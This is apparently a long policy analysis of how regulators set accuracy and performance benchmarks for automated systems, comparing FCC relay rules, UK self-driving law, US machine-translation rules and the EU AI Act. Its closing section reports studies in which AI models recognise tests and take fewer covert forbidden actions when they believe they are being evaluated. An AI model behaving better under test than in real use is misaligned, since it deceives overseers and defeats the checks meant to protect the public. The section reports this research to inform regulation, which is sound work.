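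| Annual summary of complaints | Companies keep a log and provide it on request |

Companies that offer captions or video relay may not reward people for registering or making calls, and the FCC has proposed extending this ban to IP Relay and any new internet service. It also suggested a single set of registration rules and a website where users could register directly with the database. Users would then not have to prove their identity again each time they changed companies, and no company would handle the initial application. The FCC asked about the privacy risks of direct registration. It proposed paying for video calls from Americans abroad to US embassies and consulates, whose local numbers the current rules exclude.

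Dropping the routine reports may do little harm to fraud detection. A former employee exposed AT&T's practices, and automatic call records are harder to falsify than a company's description of its own procedures. However, fully automating IP Relay calls removes the assistants who could notice a caller ordering goods with a stolen card. The FCC will therefore have fewer potential whistleblowers and will depend more on registration checks, which are looser for IP Relay than for video relay.

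ZP and ClearCaptions wanted to abolish the complaint summaries, and accessibility organisations objected. Call records can show that a call took place and how long it lasted, but not whether the interpreter interpreted well. Complaints are one of the few sources of information about interpreting quality, and under the proposal the FCC would see them only if it already had a reason to ask for them.

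## Performance benchmarks in existing rules for AI and automated systems

When the FCC certified captioning software, it compared it with human assistants rather than with an ordinary telephone call. Other laws and regulations also address how well a machine must perform when it takes over a person's work. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A US health-care regulation requires a qualified human translator to check important machine translations. The European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from systems it classes as high-risk.

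| | UK self-driving vehicles | US machine translation in health care | EU high-risk AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparator | Careful and competent human drivers | None, but a qualified translator checks important texts | None, but the system must suit its intended purpose |
| Who sets the threshold | The Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval | The translator, text by text | The company that develops the system |
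| How it is tested | Simulation, track and road tests, then yearly monitoring | No test of the software | Mostly the company's own tests, with outside assessors for some products |
| What happens on failure | No authorisation, or sanctions later | Civil rights enforcement, up to loss of federal money | Fines of up to €15 million |

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law on May 20, 2024, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write the principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would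 be without such vehicles.

The phrase "careful and competent" is already a legal benchmark for human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out. A court can use it to judge what one driver did on one occasion without working out how often careful and competent drivers crash. The Act applies it to whole fleets before they go into service, so their crash rate matters.

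The government considered other benchmarks. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 17, 2026) lists three that the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, had put forward before their January 2022 report. The first two were a competent and careful driver and a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The third would have required vehicles to be safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers.

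The department collected evidence between June and September 2025 and then drafted ten principles. Under these principles, a vehicle should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. It should interact safely with other road users and with the emergency services, and operate only within its design limits. It should also suit the territory where it operates and improve safety for everyone, without disproportionately increasing risk for any group.

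The Act would allow a higher standard, but the draft requires only equivalence with careful and competent drivers. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that demanding one could delay vehicles that would save lives. It also wanted to match a planned United Nations regulation that uses almost the same phrase.

### Which driver, and which statistics?

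The department considers a careful and competent driver safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Under the draft, any comparison should use data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. To see how large the difference could be, suppose such drivers cover 80 per cent of all miles and have 50 collisions per 100 million miles, while everyone else has 300. The average is (0.8 × 50) + (0.2 × 300), or 100. A self-driving fleet with 70 collisions per 100 million miles would crash 30 per cent less often than the average driver but 40 per cent more often than the careful ones.

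Police records can supply a figure like the 100 but not one like the 50, because calculating the lower figure would require knowing how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Defining careful drivers as those who don't crash would avoid this problem but make the comparison circular.

The department's evidence on existing vehicles also mostly compares them with the average driver. It cites research by Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, which reported 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using Waymo's data, found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than among drivers overall. If the fleet in the example had 85 per cent fewer collisions than average, it would have 15 per 100 million miles and easily beat the careful drivers as well. The choice between average and careful drivers as the benchmark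 therefore matters mainly for a company that does only slightly better than average. The department warns that Waymo's results may not hold for other operators or for Britain.

The 80 responses to the call for evidence differed on nearly every part of the comparison. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of the responses that shares the consultation paper's title, reports that some people thought the benchmark too low because it seemed to accept the current number of deaths, while others thought it realistic. One respondent wanted to compare self-driving vehicles with all drivers, and another suggested professional drivers of similar-sized vehicles. Several companies thought a comparison with human drivers was unnecessary because the planned UN regulation already requires a documented safety case.

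Respondents were equally divided over which data to use. Many suggested STATS19, the national database of road collisions, but one warned that it misses unreported collisions. Insurance claims would cover some of these. Several people wanted companies to report near misses, which can give early warning, but such figures usually don't exist for human drivers. Any comparison also has to allow for where and when the vehicles drive, because a fleet that stays on well-lit city streets in dry weather drives in easier conditions than the public does.

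None of the 65 organisations that responded was a disability group. Some respondents worried that vehicles might fail to recognise wheelchair users or people who move in unusual ways, and many wanted collision figures for each group of road users. In relay regulation, by contrast, organisations of deaf and hard of hearing people have been among the FCC's most persistent critics.

### Why the draft has no number

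Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one for now, mainly because early British deployments will be too small to show whether a fleet has met it. If careful drivers kill or seriously injure someone once every 10 million miles, it would take about 30 million miles without such an event to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet's rate is no higher. A pilot of 50 vehicles that each drive 30,000 miles a year would take 20 years to cover that distance. Collision figures also arrive too late to help the Secretary of State decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

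The draft therefore concentrates on behaviour that examiners can test in advance. Two British agencies, one of which runs the driving test, have adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which is a much clearer benchmark than a driver of ordinary care.

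The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. A driving test works for people partly because someone who drives well in traffic for 40 minutes can usually cope with roads that weren't on the test. Software may not generalise in the same way. A vehicle could signal, brake and keep its distance perfectly, yet repeatedly misread one unusual road layout. The behavioural tests are a reasonable basis for the first authorisations, but only collision data can show whether the department's expectation is right.

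A vehicle that fails the self-driving test may not drive itself on public roads. Once vehicles are in service, the Secretary of State must report on their performance every year, and the Act provides for investigations and sanctions. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. BIBA (2026), which represents British insurance brokers, reports that the final statement is due to go to Parliament in 2027. The department expects the wider framework to be ready in the second half of that year, so no application has yet been judged against the benchmark.

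### A translator's review in place of a score

The US regulation, section 92.201 of Title 45, requires hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English "meaningful access" to their services. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Language help must be free, accurate and timely, according to the government's online copy, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*.

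An organisation may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A clinic could therefore rely on machine translation alone for a parking notice, but not for instructions on taking a blood thinner. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed the requirement in 2022. *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, from the translation industry news site Slator, links the proposal to wider doubts about machine translation, including those raised by a 2021 study of Google Translate in emergency rooms.

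The regulation sets no maximum error rate, and HHS doesn't have to choose a metric or test any software. Requiring a translator's review avoids the main problem with word error rate, since a competent translator who notices a missing "not" will restore it even if the program's average error rate is low. But the requirement doesn't change as software improves, so the clinic would still have to pay for the review even if a program made fewer serious errors than most translators. The regulation also doesn't specify how accurate the reviewed text must be, so accuracy depends on the translator's skill and how much time the clinic allows.

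The rule's text sets no deadline for the review. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* describes HHS guidance that requires review "as soon as practicable". On that reading, a hospital that discharges a patient at midnight might be able to hand over the machine translation and correct it later, by which time the patient may have taken the wrong dose.

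The regulation is harder to apply to AI interpretation of speech than to machine translation, which HHS describes as "text based", according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*. When a patient needs spoken interpretation, the organisation must offer a qualified interpreter. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a legal commentary, notes that the interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages and follow accepted ethical principles. It concludes that the framework does not clearly include or exclude AI. HHS evidently wrote these conditions with a person in mind, so a hospital that offers only an AI interpreter takes a legal risk.

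For video interpreting, the regulation bans lags, choppy or blurry images, and irregular pauses. Like the early relay standards, it regulates the connection more closely than the accuracy of the communication.

HHS judges compliance case by case. Its civil rights director must give substantial weight to how important the communication was to the person and consider other relevant factors, including how effective the organisation's written language access procedures are. A mistranslated consent form would therefore weigh more heavily than a mistranslated newsletter. Section 92.201 sets no penalty of its own. Section 1557 relies on the enforcement powers in older civil rights laws, which ultimately allow the government to withdraw funding.

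### The current status of the translation rule

The translation clause was still in the code on July 20, 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the same regulations in October 2025, but HHS (2026) explained in a June 1 notice that the ruling concerned gender identity. An executive order has also declared English the official language of the United States. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that this order binds only federal agencies and leaves the duties of organisations that receive federal money unchanged.

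A change to HHS's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act could matter more. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and is one of the laws Section 1557 builds on. On July 23, 2026, HHS (2026) announced that its Title VI regulations would no longer cover disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. The change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). As recently as December 2025, the National Health Law Program (2025) advised that both Title VI and Section 1557 covered unintentional discrimination against people with limited English.

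The translation clause probably survives the July change, which amended the Title VI regulations. Section 92.201 is a separate rule, and it imposes a direct duty to provide language help. Proving a breach of that duty requires no comparison between groups. But a hospital facing enforcement could argue that the clause now goes further than the civil rights law it is based on, and HHS may be less inclined to pursue organisations that neglect translation without meaning to discriminate.

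### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The FAccT conference paper *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) examines what this requirement leaves undecided. High-risk systems include AI in some regulated products, such as MRI scanners, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as assessing creditworthiness or helping public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits. An automated agent that only answers a benefits office's telephone might fall outside the list, even if callers the agent can't understand never get a decision.

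The European Commission defines "accuracy" in the Act as the system's ability to perform the task for which it was designed, which is broader than the percentage of correct answers. The company that develops the system (the "provider") must choose suitable metrics, justify them, and document the accuracy it expects overall and for relevant groups of people. Most providers assess their own compliance, but national authorities can check it later and impose fines.

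The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose committees draft them and put them to a vote of national standards bodies. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity" with the matching legal requirements. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that this shifts the burden of evidence, since the provider can cite an accepted method instead of defending its own in detail. Providers may also prove compliance without following the standard.

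The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft in January 2026. It is meant to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to let providers decide what error rate is acceptable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard can't set that rate, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose a separate profile for each sector. A profile for software that sorts patients by urgency, for example, could set the minimum share of serious cases the software must detect.

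The starting date has also been disputed. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give August 2027 as the start of fines, which matches only the original date for products. Anyone relying on Article 15 against a benefits agency would need to check the amended text first.

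### Four choices the law leaves open

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough: the metric, how to balance several metrics, how to measure them, and the threshold. They illustrate these choices with software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. One app had a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent, but because melanoma is rare, a program that labelled every case "no melanoma" could be about as accurate.

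Suppose 10,000 people apply for an emergency benefit payment and 500 of them are entitled to it. Precision is the share of approved applicants who are entitled to the payment, and recall is the share of entitled applicants whom the system approves. An F-score combines the two. F1 weights them equally, while F2 gives more weight to recall.

| | System A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
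| Entitled people approved | 0 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Other people approved | 0 of 9,500 | 700 of 9,500 | 100 of 9,500 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92.5% | 97% |
| Precision | Undefined | 39% | 75% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

System A refuses everyone and still has higher accuracy than System B. System C has the highest accuracy and F1, but it refuses 200 people entitled to payment. System B has the highest recall and F2, but it makes 700 improper payments. Choosing between B and C means deciding how many improper payments are worth making to avoid one wrongful refusal, and a single combined score can conceal that decision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting metrics separately.

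A test may include too few people from a group to measure reliably how the system treats them. If 200 of the 10,000 applicants have a speech disability and 5 per cent of those 200 are entitled, the group's recall is based on only ten people, and one more wrongful refusal would lower it by 10 percentage points. Testing smaller groups, such as older women with speech disabilities, would require far more data or deliberate recruitment.

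The threshold depends on what the system replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software that takes over a dermatologist's check-ups should perform better than dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to. If the software is compared with a person, the provider also has to decide whether that person should be average or excellent, and whether the software must outperform them on every metric.

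They conclude that uniform thresholds can't work across everything the Act covers. That is convincing for a law that applies to both exam grading and MRI scanners, but it is a weaker argument against a threshold for one service, where the same errors recur and people can agree on which matter most. If every provider chooses its own metric and pass mark, two systems for the same benefit could both comply even if one wrongly refuses four times as many people as the other, as System C does compared with System B.

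### When the comparator is a person

A dial tone is much the same for every caller, but some benefits officers are far better than others, so a rule that requires software to match "a human" must specify which human. As with captions, comparing software with the average person now doing the job shows whether switching would leave people worse off. The average is too low as a long-term goal because it includes the mistakes of exhausted or badly trained officers. The British approach of excluding impaired and inattentive drivers gives a better goal, but an office could use it only if it knew how well its staff perform when alert and unimpaired.

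An office is better placed than the Department for Transport to find this out. It can give the same test cases to its officers and to the software, then have experts mark the results without knowing which came from the software. The comparison becomes much harder once the officers have left or started using the software themselves, so the office has to make it before then.

Equal error rates also don't guarantee equal service. Some respondents to the British call for evidence pointed out that automated vehicles may vary less than people and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. Suppose human officers misunderstand 5 per cent of callers, more or less at random. Someone who rings twice has a 0.25 per cent chance of failing both times (0.05 × 0.05). Software that always misunderstands the same 5 per cent of voices has the same average error rate, but those callers will fail every time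 they ring. An equivalence rule would have to count people who never get through as well as calls that go wrong.

The American solution of having a person check the machine's work avoids many of these difficulties, but the check takes time. A translator can correct a letter before the clinic sends it, but a claimant on a live call hears the software's answer at once. By the time an officer reviews the transcript the next day, the claimant may have already given up on a claim she was entitled to make.

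## Whether outcome standards suit AI systems that control access to services

A regulator could set a result that an automated benefits line must achieve, as the FCC did for relay waiting times, and let the office that runs the line choose the method. Scholars of regulation disagree about whether this approach can work for AI. That depends partly on what the system does and whether anyone can check the result.

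### What a performance standard needs

Montgomery and colleagues divide a performance standard into a requirement, which states the aim in words, a criterion, which puts a number on it, and a test, which shows whether a firm has reached that number. For text relay, the requirement is that callers reach an assistant promptly, the criterion is 85 per cent of calls within 10 seconds, and the test is a daily calculation from the provider's logs. For caption accuracy, the FCC has a requirement and a laboratory test but no criterion. One co-author often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe", which has neither a criterion nor a test.

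Outcome standards work only if people agree on the outcome and someone can measure it at a reasonable cost. The task must also be stable enough for last year's test to remain relevant, and firms must not be able to pass the test without achieving the outcome.

| Condition | Speed of answer in relay | Caption accuracy | Automated benefits line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed outcome | Yes | Partly, because experts weight errors differently | Partly, because offices also care about cost and fraud |
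| Measurable result | Yes, from equipment logs | On test calls, but not on real ones | Waits are easy to measure, but correct answers need expert markers |
| Stable task | Yes | Mostly | Benefit rules and software both change |
| Test that is hard to game | Fairly, once abandoned calls count | If the recordings stay secret | If test callers can pass for real ones |

A standard may leave out something important even when people agree on the outcome it measures. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), by the law professor Cary Coglianese, calls this tunnel vision. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them and left the caps off, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air-bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed endangered children and smaller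 adults. Critics of the FCC's early caption tests similarly complained that the tests used only adult men's voices. An office judged only on the answers its software gives could raise its score by sending every hard question to a queue for human staff that nobody answers.

There is also little evidence that performance standards work as well as their supporters expect. Montgomery and colleagues, who favour them, cite a study of New Zealand's building rules which found that greater flexibility without enough accountability led to worse results. Another study found that giving US oil refiners a choice of how to meet petrol rules did not reduce ozone pollution. These cases are a good reason to test a standard on a small scale before relying on it, though they don't show that prescribing a method would work better for AI.

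### The argument that AI is too varied

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, base the choice between types of rule on two facts about an industry: how much it costs the government to measure results, and how similar the firms are. Their framework leads to roughly these choices:

| | Similar firms, stable technology | Varied firms or changing technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
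| Results cheap to measure | Performance or design standards | Performance standards |
| Results costly to measure | Design standards | Management-based regulation |

US rules on dangerous chemicals illustrate the last option. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and American regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. Their 1992 rule covers sites as different as drug factories and wastewater plants, and no single method would suit every site. The rule therefore requires each firm to work out what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it and audit its own compliance every three years.

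Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that most general-purpose AI calls for this kind of regulation. They compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife with an almost unlimited number of blades. Each use creates its own risks, and a performance standard can address only risks that the regulator has identified and knows how to monitor. For example, a restaurant might use a model to take orders, which seems harmless. If the restaurant also lets customers ask the model about allergens, a wrong answer could kill someone, and a standard for taking orders would not cover that risk.

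A system that passes a test in spring may also work differently by autumn. Coglianese and Crum point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that developers reconfigure models and that new data can alter how they behave. They therefore want the law to put AI on a "leash", which lets the technology explore but requires the firm to keep watching it. Developers would have to manage risks throughout training, testing and use, and people would remain responsible.

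This argument is strong against a single accuracy threshold for all AI but much weaker against a threshold for one service. Coglianese and Crum themselves think it reasonable to require automatic brakes that use AI to pass the same test as any other brakes, and say performance standards might suit a general-purpose model that a firm uses only to check legal citations.

A regulator can therefore set the standard for the service and ignore what else the model can do. The FCC did this when it applied the same waiting-time limit to human assistants and speech recognition software. It did not have to decide how well the software should work in a car or a television. In the restaurant example, taking orders and advising on allergens would be separate services, and the owner would need to pass a separate test before offering allergen advice.

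In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) also expects standards to differ between industries. He notes that several companies usually contribute to an AI system. One may supply the data, another the model, and a third may adapt the model for the customer. A standard for the service can make the office that runs the benefits line responsible for the result and leave it to pass the duty on to suppliers by contract. Relay providers already have to do this with the companies that supply their speech recognition.

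But callers sometimes raise matters outside the service. Someone who rings about a housing payment may mention that she faces eviction tomorrow, or ask whether a claim will affect her immigration status. A test built from common questions would miss these calls. The office could limit the software to a fixed list of questions, but then the caller facing eviction might get no help. Management-based rules are useful here because they can require the office to look for unexpected problems, record them and decide in advance when a person must take over from the software.

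China has already set numerical standards for general-purpose models. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a technical standard under which developers compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. In tests, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A regulator can therefore set a performance standard for a general-purpose model if it chooses a narrow enough behaviour. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the quality or cost of these systems.

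The Chinese thresholds also have familiar weaknesses. A model can wrongly refuse 25 of 500 acceptable questions and still pass, even if all 25 are about disability. It could also answer the other 475 incorrectly and pass this part of the test, which measures refusals and not accuracy. For a benefits line, the rate of wrong answers would matter more.

Management-based rules can fail in a different way, because a firm can write a good plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less but not to carry out their plans. The plans were confidential, so neighbours could not press firms to follow them. Even when a rule requires firms to follow their plans, inspectors may find it easier to check the paperwork than to determine whether anyone is safer.

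The case for a performance standard is stronger for the ordinary questions that a benefits line handles every day. Offices can test the line by calling with questions they already know the answers to, which costs far less than predicting every use of a general-purpose model. Management duties are better suited to the rarer, less predictable calls. Coglianese and Lazer's framework supports this division because the two groups of calls differ mainly in how much it costs to measure the result.

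### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that letting industry write them would leave private companies making choices about fairness and risk that voters should control. They propose that the government set the required outcomes and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them.

Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The required outcomes could be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as a ban on unjustified discrimination in hiring. The government would test a regulator's methods before licensing it, audit its results, and suspend or revoke the licence if the results fell short. Regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but all would have to achieve the same public goals.

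For benefits phone lines, the government might limit how often the software wrongly tells callers they are not entitled to a payment. One private regulator might check this with test callers, and another might have experts review recordings of real calls. The benefits office would choose one of the regulators, and the government would learn which method worked better. This could produce tests faster than the FCC has for captions.

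The scheme still depends on the government's own measurements. To tell whether a private regulator is too lenient, the government has to find out how many callers the software misinforms, which is as hard as it would be without the private regulator. The scheme would reduce the number of firms the government has to supervise, perhaps from 1,000 AI companies to five or ten regulators. It would also help if competitors reported each other for cutting corners.

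Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk that private regulators will help their customers cheat. They cite credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Before the crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate and badly underfunded. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that would be a customer of these regulators.

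Competition also requires enough customers, and Hadfield and Clark say it may fail in a field with only two or three companies. A country with a single national benefits agency has only one customer. A public tester with secure funding would be simpler there, and the agency would not choose its own examiner. Caption testing for relay services works more like this, since MITRE runs the laboratory for the FCC, not the providers.

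### Replacing rules that presume a human

Many existing rules assume that a person does the work. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025), a submission to the White House's science office, lists several. A required member of a US flight crew must hold a medical certificate, which makes no sense for software. A federal standard requires drivers to be able to operate a car's brakes by foot. In January 2018 General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car. The road safety agency took 15 months to review the request before inviting public comment, and still had not decided when the company withdrew the request in 2020.

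Fruits and his co-authors want agencies to replace such rules with performance standards. A manufacturer would have to show that its car can stay in its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals, whether or not it has a steering wheel. Their organisation receives money from companies with interests on both sides of these debates, but the examples are easy to check and the argument about brake pedals is sound.

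A rule that protects people in more than one way is harder to replace. For example, a rule that a benefits officer must make each decision may seem aimed at accuracy, but it also gives the claimant someone who can notice that she is confused, depart from the script and later explain what happened. Replacing it with a standard that measured only the software's accuracy would remove those protections without anyone having decided to do so. The agency should therefore ask claimants and officers what the rule does for them before replacing it.

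Keeping the old rules can also leave people unprotected. The FCC's typing-speed standard and its ban on intentional alteration showed that rules written for human operators can be too weak for software as well as too strict.

Fruits and colleagues also recommend pilot schemes and waivers, so that agencies can gather evidence before they write detailed rules. They cite a 2004 law on commercial space flight, which barred most safety rules for passengers until 2023 unless there was a serious incident. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and get their consent. But a space tourist can choose not to fly, while someone who needs a benefit has to use whatever line the office provides. Delaying rules also helps only if someone collects evidence in the meantime, and the FCC collected little about real calls when it certified captioning software conditionally.

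### How far the relay comparison holds

There appears to be no published proposal to use relay regulation as a model for AI. Hadfield and Clark's scheme is similar in that the government sets outcomes, but their examples come mainly from driving, banking and facial recognition. The comparison with relay is therefore untested, and it is weakest where a system does more than pass on a message.

A relay assistant has to convey what each person says without altering it. A tester can therefore compare the assistant's words with a recording. An automated benefits line has several jobs, and each needs a different kind of check:

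| What the system does | Example | What a tester needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribes | Writes down "I care for my mother" | A recording |
| Interprets | Treats the caller as a full-time carer | The facts of the caller's life |
| Advises | Suggests a carer's payment | The benefit rules, applied to those facts |
| Refuses | Won't discuss a late claim | The office's rules on which calls it must take |
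| Decides | Rejects the claim | The decision that the law requires |

Software can transcribe a caller's words correctly and still misunderstand her situation, for example by missing that she looks after her mother only at weekends. The call would get a perfect score on word error rate, which measures only the accuracy of the transcription.

The law gives a correct answer to many questions, such as the income limit for a payment, and a tester can check the software's answers against it. Other decisions require judgement. Suppose experienced officers who review the same disability claims agree 85 per cent of the time. Requiring the software to match a particular officer in 95 per cent of cases would make little sense, because other officers could not meet that standard. The regulator could limit the numerical standard to questions with a settled answer and require a person to decide the rest.

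A mediating system may also need to alter what a caller says. An officer who picks out the two facts that matter from a rambling account is doing the job well. The FCC accepted something similar when it dropped the requirement to relay speech-to-speech calls verbatim. A ban on alteration would therefore be the wrong rule for a benefits line. A better rule would require the software to repeat the important facts to the caller and let her correct them before it uses them.

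#### What to compare the system with

The FCC can always compare relay with ordinary voice calls, but the service an AI system replaces may have been poor, and the office that ran it may never have measured it or may already have closed it.

The Australian Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that Yoo quotes, argues that regulators should compare AI with what would happen without it, and not with a "perfect world". That is sensible when an office is deciding whether to adopt a system. Suppose 1,000 people ring a benefits office that has too few staff:

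| | Staffed line | Automated line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls answered | 400 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers | 380 | 850 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 150 |
| No answer | 600 | 0 |

The automated line gives 470 more people a correct answer but misinforms 130 more. Which line is better depends on what callers do next. A caller who gets no answer will probably try again, but one who is wrongly told she is not entitled may give up. A comparison of correct answers alone would miss that difference.

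The Commission's benchmark becomes less useful once the staffed line has closed. If the alternative to the automated line is no line, almost any system looks like an improvement. Even if the office measured its staff's performance before they left, that figure would stay the same while technology improved. The figure may be acceptable as a minimum, but it would be a poor long-term goal if the office had been answering only 400 calls in 1,000.

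Benefit law provides a standard for comparison that relay never had. A claimant who meets the conditions for a payment is entitled to it, however badly the old office performed. A regulator could use the former staffed service as the minimum and the claimant's legal entitlement as the goal. The caption working group similarly advised separating what is feasible from what functional equivalence requires, but benefit law already specifies the goal.

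#### Who notices a mistake

Most wrong answers from an automated benefits line give the caller no warning, much like a caption that has lost the word "not". Software can explain a mistaken rule as fluently as a correct one, and the caller has little chance of spotting the error because she called to find out what the rule was.

Complaints would be a misleading measure of quality. Suppose two systems each handle 10,000 calls. System A misinforms 500 callers, and 2 per cent of them discover the mistake and complain, producing 10 complaints. System B misinforms only 250 but sends every caller a written explanation, so 10 per cent of the misinformed callers discover the mistake and complain, producing 25 complaints. System B receives more complaints even though it makes half as many mistakes. A regulator that penalised offices for complaints would discourage them from explaining their answers.

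A benefits office can investigate hidden errors more easily than a relay provider can, because it usually has to keep records of its dealings with claimants, while relay providers are not allowed to keep the content of calls. With proper privacy safeguards, experts could review a random sample of the office's real calls and contact people who received wrong answers.

#### Money and choice

Relay providers have a financial reason to prolong calls, but a benefits office has a reason to keep them short and refuse callers often, because it pays for its phone line and may save money when people do not claim benefits. This incentive exists even if nobody intends to deny people what they are owed. The most important safeguard would therefore be a limit on wrongful refusals, whereas the FCC's fraud controls focus on invented users and needless minutes.

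A claimant also cannot take her claim to a rival benefits office, so the standard for an automated line would have to protect service quality in ways that competition between providers does in relay. The closest parallel in relay is a prisoner who has to use whichever captioning company the prison has chosen.

### Tests that a system can recognise

A standard can also fail when a system meets it only during testing. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for nearly seven years. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected an emissions test and fully activated the pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that the deception involved 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to Fortune (2015).

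*The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* compares Volkswagen's emissions cheating with an earlier case involving makers of heavy truck engines. In the 1990s, those companies programmed their engines to meet emissions limits at the speeds and loads used in the official test, but to save fuel and pollute more on long drives. The trucks released more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million. Although regulators already knew of this method, similar cheating by Volkswagen went undetected for years.

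Outside researchers found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's cars by measuring emissions under different conditions from the official test. They measured one vehicle at 15 to 35 times the permitted level and another at 10 to 20 times, more than a year before the EPA formally accused the company. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software, because the cars passed it every time.

AI models can also tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, found that models were less likely to secretly take forbidden actions when they believed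 they were in a test. In February 2026, an expert panel warned in the International AI Safety Report that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

This evidence doesn't show that a benefits line would give test callers better answers than real callers. The Apollo study concerned deliberately concealed actions, whereas most wrong advice about benefits is probably an ordinary mistake that the software would make with either kind of caller. But the risk is greater for behaviour that the software can easily adjust, such as how patiently it questions a confused caller or how readily it transfers her to a person.

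The law on car emissions would be a poor model for dealing with this problem. The Clean Air Act bans any device that "intentionally circumvents" the standards, as EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* explains. Volkswagen designed its software to deceive the test. An AI model might learn to treat tests differently without anyone at the company intending it, so a similar ban might not cover it. A rule for AI should apply whenever a system performs much worse in real use than in tests, whatever the cause.

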